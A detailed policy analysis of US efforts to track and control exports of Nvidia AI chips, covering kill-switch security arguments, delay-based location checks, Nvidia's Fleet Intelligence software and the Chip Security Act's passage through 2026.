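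The US government sometimes attaches conditions when it loosens controls, as it did when it required H200s to go through inspection, so officials would plausibly accept a location check as a condition for other sales. But the main approvals of this period did not depend on one. The H20 returned to the market without a location check, and permission to sell the H200 followed trade negotiations and months of lobbying by Huang. The government also obtained a 25 percent tariff on the H200. A chipmaker could reasonably conclude that it would gain market access faster by lobbying and paying the Treasury than by adding security features.

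A location check also wouldn't help Nvidia sell China a chip that US rules forbid there, because it would only confirm that the chip was in the wrong country. It would help in countries like Malaysia, where the United States is willing to allow sales but worries about resale. The chipmakers and their critics could therefore both be right, since tracking might give Beijing another reason to refuse Nvidia's chips while making Washington more relaxed about sales to other countries.

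Whether that would be a good bargain for Nvidia depends on how much the United States would relax its restrictions. In 2025 Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that location checks are only useful if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that it might soon stop caring. Congress's renewed interest in the bill the following summer suggests that he was too pessimistic, at least about lawmakers.

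### Do chipmakers profit from diverted chips?

Harsher critics say Nvidia opposes tracking because it makes money from smuggling. The Foundation for American Innovation wondered whether companies were "afraid of what we'll find", and the Center for AI Safety says Nvidia "will say anything to keep selling chips". Neither group offers direct evidence, so the accusation rests mainly on Nvidia's incentives.

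Those incentives exist but seem fairly small. The Center for AI Safety values the 140,000 chips that smugglers may have taken to China in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion. Even if Nvidia had received all of that, it would have been only 4 to 5 percent of its revenue that year. Nvidia probably received less, since resellers also take a profit.

Nvidia would not necessarily have lost those sales if tracking had stopped the smugglers. In November 2025 it said that cloud companies had sold out of capacity and that supplies of memory and other inputs were limiting its growth. Other customers would probably have bought many of the same chips. This weakens both the profit motive for resisting tracking and the industry's claim about lost revenue, because Nvidia could often sell elsewhere what it did not sell to China. The H20 was an exception because it was made for China. In the quarter to October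 2026, Nvidia's revenue doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, though sales of the H200's generation of chips to China made up only about 2 percent of it.

Nvidia may have had a stronger reason to avoid tracking than profit from smuggled chips. A seller's legal responsibility for diversion depends largely on what it knows. A company that received location reports from hundreds of thousands of chips would therefore have to investigate the suspicious ones, and might have to stop supplying customers it wanted to keep. Even an honest chipmaker might prefer to leave the investigating to the government.

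## August 2025: Nvidia's security case against kill switches

On 5 August 2025, five days after China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip, the company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber. He argued that a built-in way to disable chips would help attackers as well as governments. This is a strong objection to a command that can stop many chips at once. It is weaker against licences that expire, and most of it does not apply to location checks, which cannot disable anything.

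### Reber's argument

HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* read the post as an answer to American lawmakers as well as to Beijing. Beijing wanted to know about chips already on sale, and Reber replied that they contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. He cited no outside audit of the H20, so a suspicious buyer still had to take Nvidia's word for it. For lawmakers, he explained why adding a kill switch would be a mistake. His argument runs roughly as follows:

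1. Secure systems have several layers of protection, so that one weakness cannot bring everything down. A kill switch is a single point of failure, because whoever controls it can get past all the layers.
2. Hackers and hostile governments would try to take over the switch, so building one would be "a gift" to them.
3. Owners could not remove a switch from the hardware, so it would be a permanent flaw.
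4. The damage could spread far beyond AI companies, because Nvidia's GPUs also run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems and self-driving cars.
5. The law should keep requiring companies to fix vulnerabilities and should never require them to create any.

Reber said he was arguing against controls that could disable a chip "without user knowledge and consent". The controls in the published proposals for operating licences would not be secret, so his claim that there is no "good" secret backdoor is hard to dispute but does not address those proposals. However, he also called hard-coded, single-point controls "always a bad idea", and most of his reasons would apply to a control that everyone knew about.

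### Why one command could stop many chips

To shut down a hundred data centres today, an attacker has to break into a hundred networks, each with its own passwords and staff. A kill switch could let them do it with a single break-in. Chips of the same model contain the same circuits and, in the simplest design, the same public key for checking commands, so a command that works on one chip works on all. Designers could make each command name a particular chip, but a thief with the signing key could sign a command for every chip.

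Anderson and Fuloria (2010), in *Who controls the off switch?*, described the same danger in household electricity meters. Power companies were installing millions of "smart" meters with a remote off switch, mainly to move customers with unpaid bills onto prepaid electricity. In the worst case, an attacker takes over the control centre and switches off every meter, then changes the meters' cryptographic keys so that the company cannot switch them on again. Electricians have to bypass the meters by hand, people die of cold or because medical equipment fails, and replacing the meters takes years.

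Something similar happened on a smaller scale on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), an attack on the company's satellite internet service affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The attacker entered the management network through a misconfigured remote-access device and sent commands to many modems at once. Viasat says these were legitimate management commands, but they overwrote essential data in the modems' memory. The incident supports Reber's warning about central control, but the modems had no purpose-built kill switch, so it also shows that ordinary maintenance tools can be just as dangerous.

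AI chips are harder to reach than meters or modems, because data centres normally block unexpected traffic. But a kill switch that worked only when the owner let the command through would be of little use against smugglers. To make it reliable, a government might have to require a permanent connection, which would expose lawful owners too.

### Hospitals, permanent flaws and the law

Reber's list of uses includes casino machines and game consoles, which were not really the focus of the proposals in Congress. The 15 July draft of the Chip Security Act, from three weeks before his post, covered only products marketed for AI data centres. Hospitals may still depend on data-centre chips through rented cloud services, so the narrower scope reduces the danger but does not remove it.

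The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also warned that kill switches could put lives at risk if the underlying systems had no way to shut down safely or switch to a backup. Hospitals need such arrangements anyway, because any chip can fail. But the usual backup for a broken GPU is another GPU, often of the same kind, and a kill switch could stop both.

Experts on hardware security share Reber's worry about permanence. Drawing partly on interviews with them, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that controls built into AI chips will probably have flaws that can't be repaired without a major effort, which could include replacing millions of chips. One expert said that researchers had broken every hardware security module they had obtained, even though these devices are designed to protect keys. However, these flaws would let owners escape the control, which is a problem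 for the government and not for a hospital. Reber was worried about flaws that would let a stranger use the control. Those might be just as hard to repair, but evidence of flaws that help owners does not show that flaws that help strangers are likely.

His own examples of vulnerabilities, Spectre and Meltdown, were processor design flaws that manufacturers contained largely through software and firmware updates, some of which slowed the processors. A hardware flaw is therefore not always permanent in practice. A flaw in a kill switch would be unusually difficult to contain, because the switch's designers would have tried to stop the owner from changing it.

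The legal step in Reber's argument is the weakest. He named no particular law, and current law cannot settle whether Congress should pass a different one. He also wrote that until recently everybody accepted that companies should fix vulnerabilities and not create them, but a few lines later he cited a counterexample, the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993. He said Clipper's flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with it, though the flaw Blaze found did not expose anyone's calls.

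### Phones, cars and who holds the control

Some supporters of kill switches compare them to the smartphone features "find my phone" and "remote wipe". Reber replied that these are optional software features that the user controls. He compared a hardware kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving.

Who can use a control matters more than whether it is in hardware or software. A hardware switch that only the owner could operate would be useful against theft, but even a software switch would be dangerous while installed if a stranger could operate it. Reber's distinction still makes sense for customers, who can refuse or delete optional software. But smugglers can delete it too, so the kind of feature he accepts could not do what governments want from a kill switch.

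The car comparison works even if the dealer tells the buyer about the remote control, so it shows why disclosure might not satisfy a customer. But it exaggerates the danger of an operating licence. A brake that comes on at full speed could kill the driver, whereas a licence has an expiry date that the owner can plan for. An expired licence would be more like a car that won't start because the dealer has not renewed its permit, though many buyers would not want that either.

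### The keys Nvidia already holds

Nvidia's private key for signing firmware could already serve as a kill switch. A chip with secure boot accepts any firmware with a valid signature, so someone who stole the key could sign a version that makes the chip useless. Petrie warned in 2024 that an attacker might be able to persuade an employee to plant a backdoor instead of stealing the key.

Some of the H100's protections could make recovery harder. The chip rejects firmware older than a recorded minimum version. If malicious firmware could raise that minimum, the chip would reject Nvidia's earlier, working versions. Nvidia could sign a newer version, but only chips that still accepted updates could use it. Nvidia's H100 documentation also mentions key revocation, which makes a chip stop accepting a stolen key. This would probably help only chips that received the revocation before the attacker's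 firmware.

Nvidia has lost signing secrets before. After hackers broke into its network in early 2022, criminals used at least two stolen certificates to make malware look like genuine Nvidia software, according to TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware*. The certificates had expired, but ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* reported that Windows could still load programs signed with them. These certificates were for Windows software, not GPU firmware, and Nvidia may well guard its firmware key more carefully, but the theft shows that even a large technology company can fail to protect such secrets.

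In principle, the US government could also openly demand that Nvidia sign firmware that disables certain chips, even if the hardware contained no kill switch. HotHardware compared Reber's post to Apple's fight with the FBI over access to iPhones after a mass shooting in San Bernardino. The FBI wanted Apple to write and sign a weaker version of the phone's software.

A kill switch would nevertheless add to the risk, mainly because it would take control away from the owner. Data-centre operators normally choose when to install new firmware, and careful ones try it on a few machines first so they can stop if those fail. An attacker with Nvidia's key would therefore also have to break into many data centres or deceive their operators. A kill switch has to work without the owner's cooperation, so it cannot let the owner decide when to apply it.

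A kill switch would also add another key to protect. Officials would have to keep it ready for use at short notice, while Nvidia can lock its firmware key away between releases. Suppose thieves had a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing each key in a given year, and the two chances were independent. Their chance of stealing at least one would be almost 2 in 1,000. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why an existing risk is a poor excuse for adding a similar one. The harm would depend on which key they stole.

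| Stolen key | What the thief could do | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's firmware-signing key | Sign firmware that disables chips or spies on their users | Operators decide whether and when to install it |
| Key for a kill switch | Stop every chip that the command can reach | Blocking the command, or limits built into the chip |
| Key for operating licences | Keep smuggled chips running | Different keys for different batches of chips |
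| One chip's identity key | Impersonate that chip in a location check | The key works for only one chip |

### Designs meant to reduce the danger

A thief with the key for operating licences could not use it to stop anyone's chips. An attacker could stop them only by destroying the keys or preventing owners from renewing their licences. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) considered these dangers for a hardware version of licensing, which is much harder for owners to remove than his firmware version.

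He proposed putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip. Each block would control something simple but essential, such as addition or data routing. It would generate a random number, wait for a licence signed for that number, and then allow a certain amount of use. Ten thousand blocks would need about 0.5 percent as many transistors as an H100 has. To escape the control, an owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the chip.

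Every block depends on the licensing office, so although the blocks protect the government from the owner, they do not protect the owner from a failure at that office. Besides the multiple signatures he had proposed in 2024, Petrie suggests keeping backup copies of the keys in different places and making licences last for days, to allow time to repair a broken connection. In an emergency, someone could send licences by satellite or carry them to the data centre on a storage device.

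Some of these measures work against each other. Suppose *n* organisations each hold a key and any *k* of them can issue a licence. A thief would have to steal *k* keys to unlock smuggled chips. An attacker who wanted to stop lawful chips would have to destroy *n* − *k* + 1 keys, leaving too few to sign. If any three out of five can sign, the thief has to steal three keys and the attacker has to destroy three. If all five have to sign, the thief needs all five keys, but destroying just one would stop every chip. Backups make keys harder to destroy but give thieves more copies to steal.

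With a kill switch that acts on command, requiring more signatures protects the lawful owner, because an attacker needs *k* required keys to trigger it. But the government may be unable to act if some signatories are unavailable or refuse.

The number of licences is another difficulty. To calculate how rarely the random numbers would repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, which is 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Officials could not approve them one by one, so networked computers would probably have to sign them automatically, and an attacker might misuse those computers without copying a key. As in the firmware version, a chip loses its allowance when it loses power, so a data centre recovering from a blackout would need new licences before it could do any work.

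Anderson and Fuloria suggested other limits for electricity meters. Special equipment could let the regulator transfer control of only a few thousand meters a day, and a meter could give its owner fourteen days' notice before it moved to prepayment. A notice period would suit AI chips well. It would give a hospital time to object or find other machines, and it would do little to weaken enforcement, since a smuggled chip is useful for years. The meters could also have an emergency reserve that the customer releases by pressing a button. On an AI chip, the reserve would have to be small because smugglers would use it too.

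Reber and his opponents agree that outside checks are needed. He called for "independent validation" of security, and Petrie wanted researchers with no ties to chipmakers to try to break the licensing firmware. For the hardware version, Petrie also wanted auditors to take apart a sample of finished chips and photograph their circuits, in case someone tampered with the design at the factory. Disclosure and audits would expose secret functions and catch some mistakes, but they would not change who can stop the chip.

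*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a security processor that could enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. If the owner set the rules, the design would largely meet Reber's demand for user control, but it would not stop a smuggler who owned the chip.

A licence with several signatories, a long notice period and expiry dates spread over the year would remove much of the danger of a sudden mass shutdown. Reber's "always" is therefore too strong. But these designs have not yet been built, and the owner would depend on an outside office for as long as the chip was in use.

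### Do location checks create the same danger?

Reber did not mention the Chip Security Act or delay-based location checks. These checks include no command to stop a chip, so an attacker who took over the landmark servers could cause unnecessary investigations but could not shut down any chips without also finding a flaw in their software.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that location checks would create weaknesses of their own. It feared that attackers might find or disable sensitive chips, and warned that older chips could keep old flaws after the government updated its rules. Security staff already struggle to look after products that their makers no longer support. The concern about old flaws is reasonable for chips that change hands and stay in use for years, but it applies less to a check in software, which the maker can update or withdraw, than to one built into the silicon.

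CSIS reports a similar criticism, that chips "calling home" would give attackers more places to attack. It adds that the bill does not explain how to verify a chip's location if an attacker has compromised the protected part of the chip that the check relies on. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) feared that a tracking system might broadcast the positions of sensitive sites. He is a government-relations strategist, not a security researcher, and he was partly thinking of GPS components and beacons, which a delay-based check does not need.

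The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied to such criticism that the bill required neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. It defined a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access to a system, whereas location software would be visible to the chip's owner. The software would run separately from the customer's work, much as temperature monitoring does, without seeing it or slowing it down. The group also pointed out that operators already record each chip's power use, which might reveal when a company is training a model. Knowing a chip's location to within 50 miles seems fairly harmless by comparison.

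This is a good answer to the claim that a location check is a kill switch. Transformer likewise concluded that the delay-based method needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. The two sides were also partly discussing different texts. The cybersecurity centre criticised the bill as introduced in May, while the Action Fund quoted the clause on kill switches that drafters added later.

But the Action Fund overstated how much control owners would keep. It quoted Nvidia as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but left out the first word of Reber's sentence, "optional". The bill would have made location checks compulsory. The group also said location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem, but the 15 July draft still allowed the Commerce Department to keep its own registry of chips and their users, which is what attackers would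 most want to steal.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a later version of the bill, addressed some of these worries by specifying that nothing in it directed Commerce to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States. That largely answers the concern about American government and military computers, provided that chipmakers do not install the same software everywhere for convenience, but it does less to reassure allied countries. The amendment also slightly weakened a protection in the 2025 draft, which did not direct Commerce to require anything that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The new text says "meaningfully undermine".

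### Independent security experts

Few security experts without a stake in the dispute seem to have commented on AI chips in particular. Alec Muffett, a security engineer, dismissed the bill in a brief blog post in June 2026, *Chips Security Act gains industry support*. He said it would invite supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a product before it reaches the customer, and attacks like those by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into American telephone companies and reportedly reached the companies' systems for court-ordered wiretaps.

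That case arguably supports Reber's argument better than the Clipper chip does, because foreign spies seem to have exploited access that the law required. Still, a wiretap system holds much more valuable information than a system that records which country a chip is in. Muffett did not explain how an attacker would use a location check to do anything worse.

Bruce Schneier, one of the best-known writers on computer security, reported China's accusation against Nvidia without endorsing or rejecting it. His readers raised the technical doubts on that page.

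Petrie has made the most detailed case for off switches of any specialist. He is independent of the chipmakers but not neutral. Transformer identifies him as an expert at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI. The institute also funds Transformer's publisher, as Transformer disclosed.

Anderson and Fuloria wrote long before the dispute and had no position on AI chips. They called remote off switches in millions of meters "a shocking vulnerability", which is close to Reber's view, but they discussed ways to make the switches safer rather than simply rejecting them. They gave a similar warning about software updates, which Nvidia's chips already have. They preferred to avoid using the switch where possible. For example, a power company short of electricity could raise a customer's price tenfold for two hours and let the customer decide what to turn off. A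 comparable approach for a chip that might be in the wrong country would be to check its location and send an inspector.

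## December 2025: Nvidia offers optional location software

On 10 December 2025, four months after Reber's post against kill switches, Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country its AI chips were in. Customers could choose whether to install it. The software reads information from a chip but cannot switch the chip off, so it fits the exception Reber had made for optional software under the user's control. Because it is optional, it could do little about smugglers, who would not install it.

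### From a news report to a product

Reuters had revealed the software a day earlier. Its updated story, which Free Malaysia Today published as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), reported that Nvidia had been demonstrating the feature privately in recent months. Nvidia had built the software to let customers monitor the performance of large numbers of chips. According to a company official, it would also measure delays in communication with Nvidia's servers to locate a chip about as well as other internet-based services can. It would work first on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, because they have more features for attestation than the older Hopper and Ampere chips.

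Nvidia's own announcement, *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*, presents the software as a way to save energy, find overheating chips and catch failing parts. It does not mention countries or reply times, and it mentions tracking only to deny that Nvidia's GPUs have "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The denial covers only hardware tracking, but an Nvidia official had just described a way to locate chips with software. Nvidia had reason to be discreet, because a foreign customer might welcome a free maintenance tool but not a tracker.

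In May 2026 Nvidia made the software generally available under the name Fleet Intelligence. It is free for companies that own, operate or rent Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Early users included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs in the background on each server, and enrols it using a code from the customer's Nvidia account. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, the agent then repeats the same steps:

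1. It reads measurements from the GPUs through Nvidia's driver and existing monitoring tools, and information about the server from the operating system.
2. It checks these for signs of trouble, such as overheating or memory errors.
3. It makes the results available on the server and, if the customer has enrolled it, sends them to Nvidia's cloud service.

The customer can then see all its machines on one dashboard. Nvidia already had a tool for diagnosing GPUs locally, but TechSpot points out that it had no central display. So the main change was that the measurements went to Nvidia.

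According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent records each GPU's serial number, the server's public internet address, and the driver and firmware versions. It also takes regular readings of temperature, power, memory use, errors and how busy different parts of the chip are. This telemetry does not include the customer's models or files, but it gives some indication of what the customer is doing. For example, Nvidia collects one measurement partly because it helps to analyse inference with models compressed to use simpler numbers.

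A location check alone would need much less information, just the chip's identity and the time it took to reply. A customer worried about American surveillance might therefore find Fleet Intelligence more intrusive than the check in the Chip Security Act. But the customer can turn off parts of the agent or choose not to install it.

Nvidia's *Usage* states that the agent should need less than 500 megabytes of memory and less than 1 percent of the server's main processor. At least for software tracking, this is further evidence against the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's warning that tracking would require extra components and power.

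Once a day, or when the customer asks, the agent also checks the GPU's integrity through attestation. According to Nvidia's technical post of May 2026, the GPU measures its firmware and configuration and signs the measurements. A separate Nvidia service verifies them and compares them with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware. The result is a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the chip is a genuine Nvidia GPU with unaltered firmware, but it does not show the chip's location.

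When Fleet Intelligence became generally available, it supported Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. A later version added the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*. But attestation works only on Blackwell and newer chips. For older ones, Nvidia has to rely on unsigned information from the agent, which a dishonest owner could alter.

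PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* noted that the $160 million smuggling operation US prosecutors had announced shortly before the launch involved H100s and H200s, both Hopper chips. The earlier demonstration on the H100 showed that Hopper chips can sign a reply too. Nvidia may have had good security reasons for leaving them out of the stronger check, but the check therefore missed many of the chips smugglers were known to be moving.

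### How it could locate a chip

The server's public internet address gives a rough location, which an owner can easily disguise. Operators can also sort their machines into "compute zones", which Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes as groups in similar locations, such as data centres, states or countries. The operator supplies each zone's name, so someone in Shenzhen could enter "Singapore". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* mistakenly took these zones to mean that the software could detect where the hardware was.

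Reply times are harder to fake than internet addresses. If a machine has a Singapore internet address but takes 40 milliseconds to reply to a server there, the chip may be in another country and connecting through a relay in Singapore.

Nvidia has explained much less about this part of the service. Its technical pages do not describe how it would infer a country from a delay, and its list of collected data includes neither location nor reply time. The feature could still exist, because Nvidia's servers could do the timing themselves. Version 1.5 added measurements of network delay on the way to Nvidia's servers, but according to the release notes, these are for monitoring performance and troubleshooting.

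The reliability of the location check also depends heavily on what answers the timing signal. If ordinary software on the server answers, the delay shows only where that software is running. A smuggler could leave one server in Singapore to answer the signals and pass on reports about chips in China. This would not work if the GPU itself had to sign each challenge.

Fleet Intelligence seems to have the parts needed for the stronger version. When a customer enrols the agent, it stores an address on Nvidia's servers where it can get a "nonce", a single-use random number. The nonce presumably stops anyone from submitting an old integrity report as a new one. If Nvidia also timed the signed reply, it would have the delay-based check that IAPS proposed in 2024, with its own servers as the landmarks. It is unclear from Nvidia's documentation whether Nvidia times the reply.

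### What Nvidia can do with the connection

Fleet Intelligence cannot send a chip a command to stop, slow down or change its settings. Nvidia told Reuters that it could not control the monitored machines remotely, and that the data it received was "read only". When the service finds a fault, it can suggest a repair, but the operator has to carry it out. Attestation may require sending the chip a random number, but only for the chip to sign.

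A later version of the software could in principle exceed these limits, since customers install the agent with administrator rights. But customers decide whether to install an update, and anyone can read the agent's code, which Nvidia has published under a licence that also lets people modify it (Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence Agent*). Customers can also have the agent write sample data to a file to see what it would send. Reber had called for independent validation of security, which is far easier for a published program than for a circuit inside a chip.

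However, outsiders cannot inspect the whole system. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* requires a package of monitoring tools with "proprietary" in its name, and Nvidia runs the servers that receive the data. A customer could study the agent and watch its network traffic, but would have to trust Nvidia about what happened to the data afterwards.

The service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer chooses a different period. The customer's authorised staff can see the data, and cloud companies can receive alerts about machines that their tenants use. Nvidia also collects anonymous information about faults from all its users, which it plans to use to predict failures. The documentation does not describe sending any data to the US government. But because Nvidia is an American company, a foreign government would probably assume that American authorities could obtain its records.

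An owner can stop sharing data by turning off the agent or withdrawing a machine from the service with a single command. The agent can also run offline and save its results to local files. This is useful in an isolated data centre, but Nvidia then receives nothing it could use to check the machine's location.

### Did Nvidia contradict itself?

Some coverage made the launch look like a reversal. In August, Reuters' *Nvidia reiterates its chips have no backdoors, urges US against location verification* (2025) had treated Reber's post as an argument against location checks, although Reber did not mention them. PC Gamer quoted the post in its report on the new software and said it was debatable whether the tracking would count as a backdoor.

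| | Kill switch that Reber rejected | Software that Nvidia announced | Location check in the Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional or compulsory? | Compulsory | Optional | Compulsory for exported chips |
| Hardware or software? | Hardware | Software | Either, or a physical measure such as an audit |
| What could an outsider do? | Disable the chip | Read data about it | Learn where it is |
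| Would the owner know? | Not necessarily | Yes | Normally yes |
| Could the owner remove it? | No | Yes, at any time | Perhaps, but the exporter might have to report it as tampering |

Nvidia did not contradict Reber's position by offering this software. The software differs from what he rejected in every row of the table, and it closely matches what he accepted, "optional software features, controlled by the user". Nvidia's August post had also said that the company had always supported performance monitoring. The software is not a backdoor in the usual sense either, because the owner installs it and gives it access, so it doesn't bypass any security.

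However, the launch weakened some of the industry's other arguments. Nvidia had reportedly claimed in May that it could not track its products after sale, and the trade associations had warned in July that location checks might make chips less secure. Nvidia would find it hard to argue that reporting a chip's location is inherently dangerous while offering customers a program that can do it. Software experts also told Reuters that Nvidia could build location checks without compromising its products' security.

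The associations' demand for tests against determined opponents was still reasonable, because software that locates the chips of willing customers has not had to withstand anyone trying to cheat.

After December, the main difference between Nvidia's offer and the bill was that Nvidia's software was optional. A year later, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, Fleet Intelligence.

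### What an optional tool can and cannot do

A shell company that plans to send servers on to China has no reason to install the agent, and may never switch the machines on. The final buyer does not need it either, because the chips work normally without it. Nvidia also cannot treat a chip's failure to report as a warning sign if most lawful customers' chips do not report either.

A location tool's value for finding smuggled chips depends heavily on how many honest customers use it. Suppose, for illustration, that one chip in 100 is smuggled and that smuggled chips never report their location. If 5 percent of lawful chips report, about one in 95 of the chips that don't report is smuggled, so checking those is barely better than picking chips at random. If 95 percent of lawful chips report, the figure is about one in six, which would give inspectors a useful list.

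Fleet Intelligence was far from that point. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it monitored more than 100,000 GPUs in late November 2026. Epoch AI's central estimate is that about 466,000 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

The tool might still catch a careless user who installed it on a smuggled chip. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Nvidia could not switch off such a chip, but could probably use the data to work out how it had reached the user. The serial number, for instance, might identify the original sale.

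Honest operators have more to gain from the software. A cloud company with data centres in several countries can notice when a machine stops reporting or appears at an unexpected internet address. If it bought Blackwell chips through a reseller, attestation can confirm that they are genuine. Since version 1.5, it has also been able to request an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia, which it could show to a regulator or a lender. The signature would show that the report came from Nvidia, but not that the zone names in it are correct.

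Such evidence could be very useful to companies in countries that the US government distrusts. Richard Rudometkin is a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia. In November 2026 he told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence helped the company get approval for sales there, "then, by all means, we're going to do it".

His answer suggests how a voluntary tool could indirectly help against smuggling. Agreeing to monitoring is riskier for smugglers than for honest companies, so a seller or regulator could learn something from who agrees. But companies have a reason to volunteer only if they get something in return, such as faster approval, and Nvidia's December announcement included no such benefit.

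### Washington and Beijing

Neither government seems to have responded publicly to the software. American officials had been considering something similar since the summer. In August, Michael Kratsios, who helped write the White House's AI Action Plan, said there was discussion of "the types of software or physical changes you could make to the chips" to track them better (Taipei Times, 2025).

Nvidia's software might also have helped it comply with the Chip Security Act. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), the July version of the bill, accepted location checks that used "secure software" and a trusted landmark server. The Commerce Department would have had to decide whether a server belonging to the chip's maker was trusted enough.

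The bill's sponsors did not think a voluntary product was enough. In a later letter, Cotton and Huizenga asked the government to start requiring "technical anti-diversion solutions" for advanced chips without waiting for Congress to pass the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigned for the bill, argued that the technology was proven because Nvidia agreed it could verify locations with software. Nvidia had agreed that the method was feasible, but had not agreed that it would stop a smuggler.

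The news came at an awkward time for Nvidia's business in China. Chinese regulators had questioned the company about tracking in July, and two days before Nvidia confirmed that the software existed, President Trump had said he would allow exports of the H200 to China. PC Gamer wrote that the Chinese government might dislike that the chips could report back to an American company, but added that any device that contacts a server could arguably be tracked in a similar way.

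On 12 December, the White House adviser David Sacks said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips". Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported that he was citing news stories and attributed the rejection to China's preference for its own chips. The location software was probably not the cause, because Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips, not the H200, and a Chinese buyer could have chosen not to install it.

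## January to November 2026: the dispute over whether tracking is feasible

In March 2026 the SIA opposed the Chip Security Act, calling its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Later that month a House committee approved the bill unanimously. Research published during the year suggests that a location check can usually show that a chip is not in China, at a small cost per chip. More doubt remains about isolated data centres, chips already sold and the work required of resellers. In November Bill Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the bill's requirements.

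### From the committee vote to the June amendment

By February 2026 the bill had nine sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House, according to *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group American Security Fund and the company GeoComply, which sells location checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in late March, NBC News reported in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The Senate's version was still at the first stage in June.

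The annual defence bill offered a faster route because Congress passes one almost every year. At the end of June, Huizenga proposed adding the Chip Security Act to it. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). By 8 December, the House's bill included the act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

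| | Bill as introduced, May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A location rule within 180 days | An assessment of possible methods, with a report to Congress within 210 days |
| Draft rules for public comment | No separate deadline | Within 270 days |
| What becomes compulsory | Location verification, within 180 days | A way to tell whether a chip has illegally gone to a "destination of concern", within one year |
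| Methods that count | Software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, with no examples | The same, with examples: on-site audits, certification by a US company or another reliable body, timed replies to a landmark server |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion | Commerce may require reports when a check fails |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce may require them |

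Some of these changes, including the one-year deadline, date from the draft of July 2025. A more important change in the June text would make Commerce study the methods before requiring any. It would have to recommend mechanisms that were effective, technically feasible and cost-effective, and that protected American leadership in technology. The compulsory rule would then apply only "to the extent consistent with" those recommendations. The committee's version had required verification "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

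This answers much of the complaint that Congress was ordering something that might be impossible, because officials would first have to determine whether it was possible. But Commerce would have only 60 days between its report and the draft rules, and another 95 days to consider comments and publish the final ones. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, thought even a year was far too long and wanted Commerce to act well before the deadline.

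The amendment also requires less precise information about a chip's location than the original bill did. Commerce would only need to know whether someone had diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to another country on Commerce's list. IAPS had concluded in 2024 that delay-based checks were ready for this narrower task but not for finding a chip's position.

Huizenga's text would also let Commerce choose different methods for different regions and companies, so it could try a location check in a few high-risk countries before extending it. Commerce would have to explain how the rules would work in countries whose privacy laws restrict sending data abroad. A company that only manufactures chips designed by others, such as TSMC, would not be responsible for the mechanism.

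### The SIA's objection

John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), said on 3 March in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that the association could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He also called the features complex and costly, and warned that rushing them into law could undermine trust in American chips.

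The term "on-chip" described the bill poorly, because drafts since the previous July had allowed on-site audits. "Blanket" became less accurate in June, when the amendment let methods vary by region.

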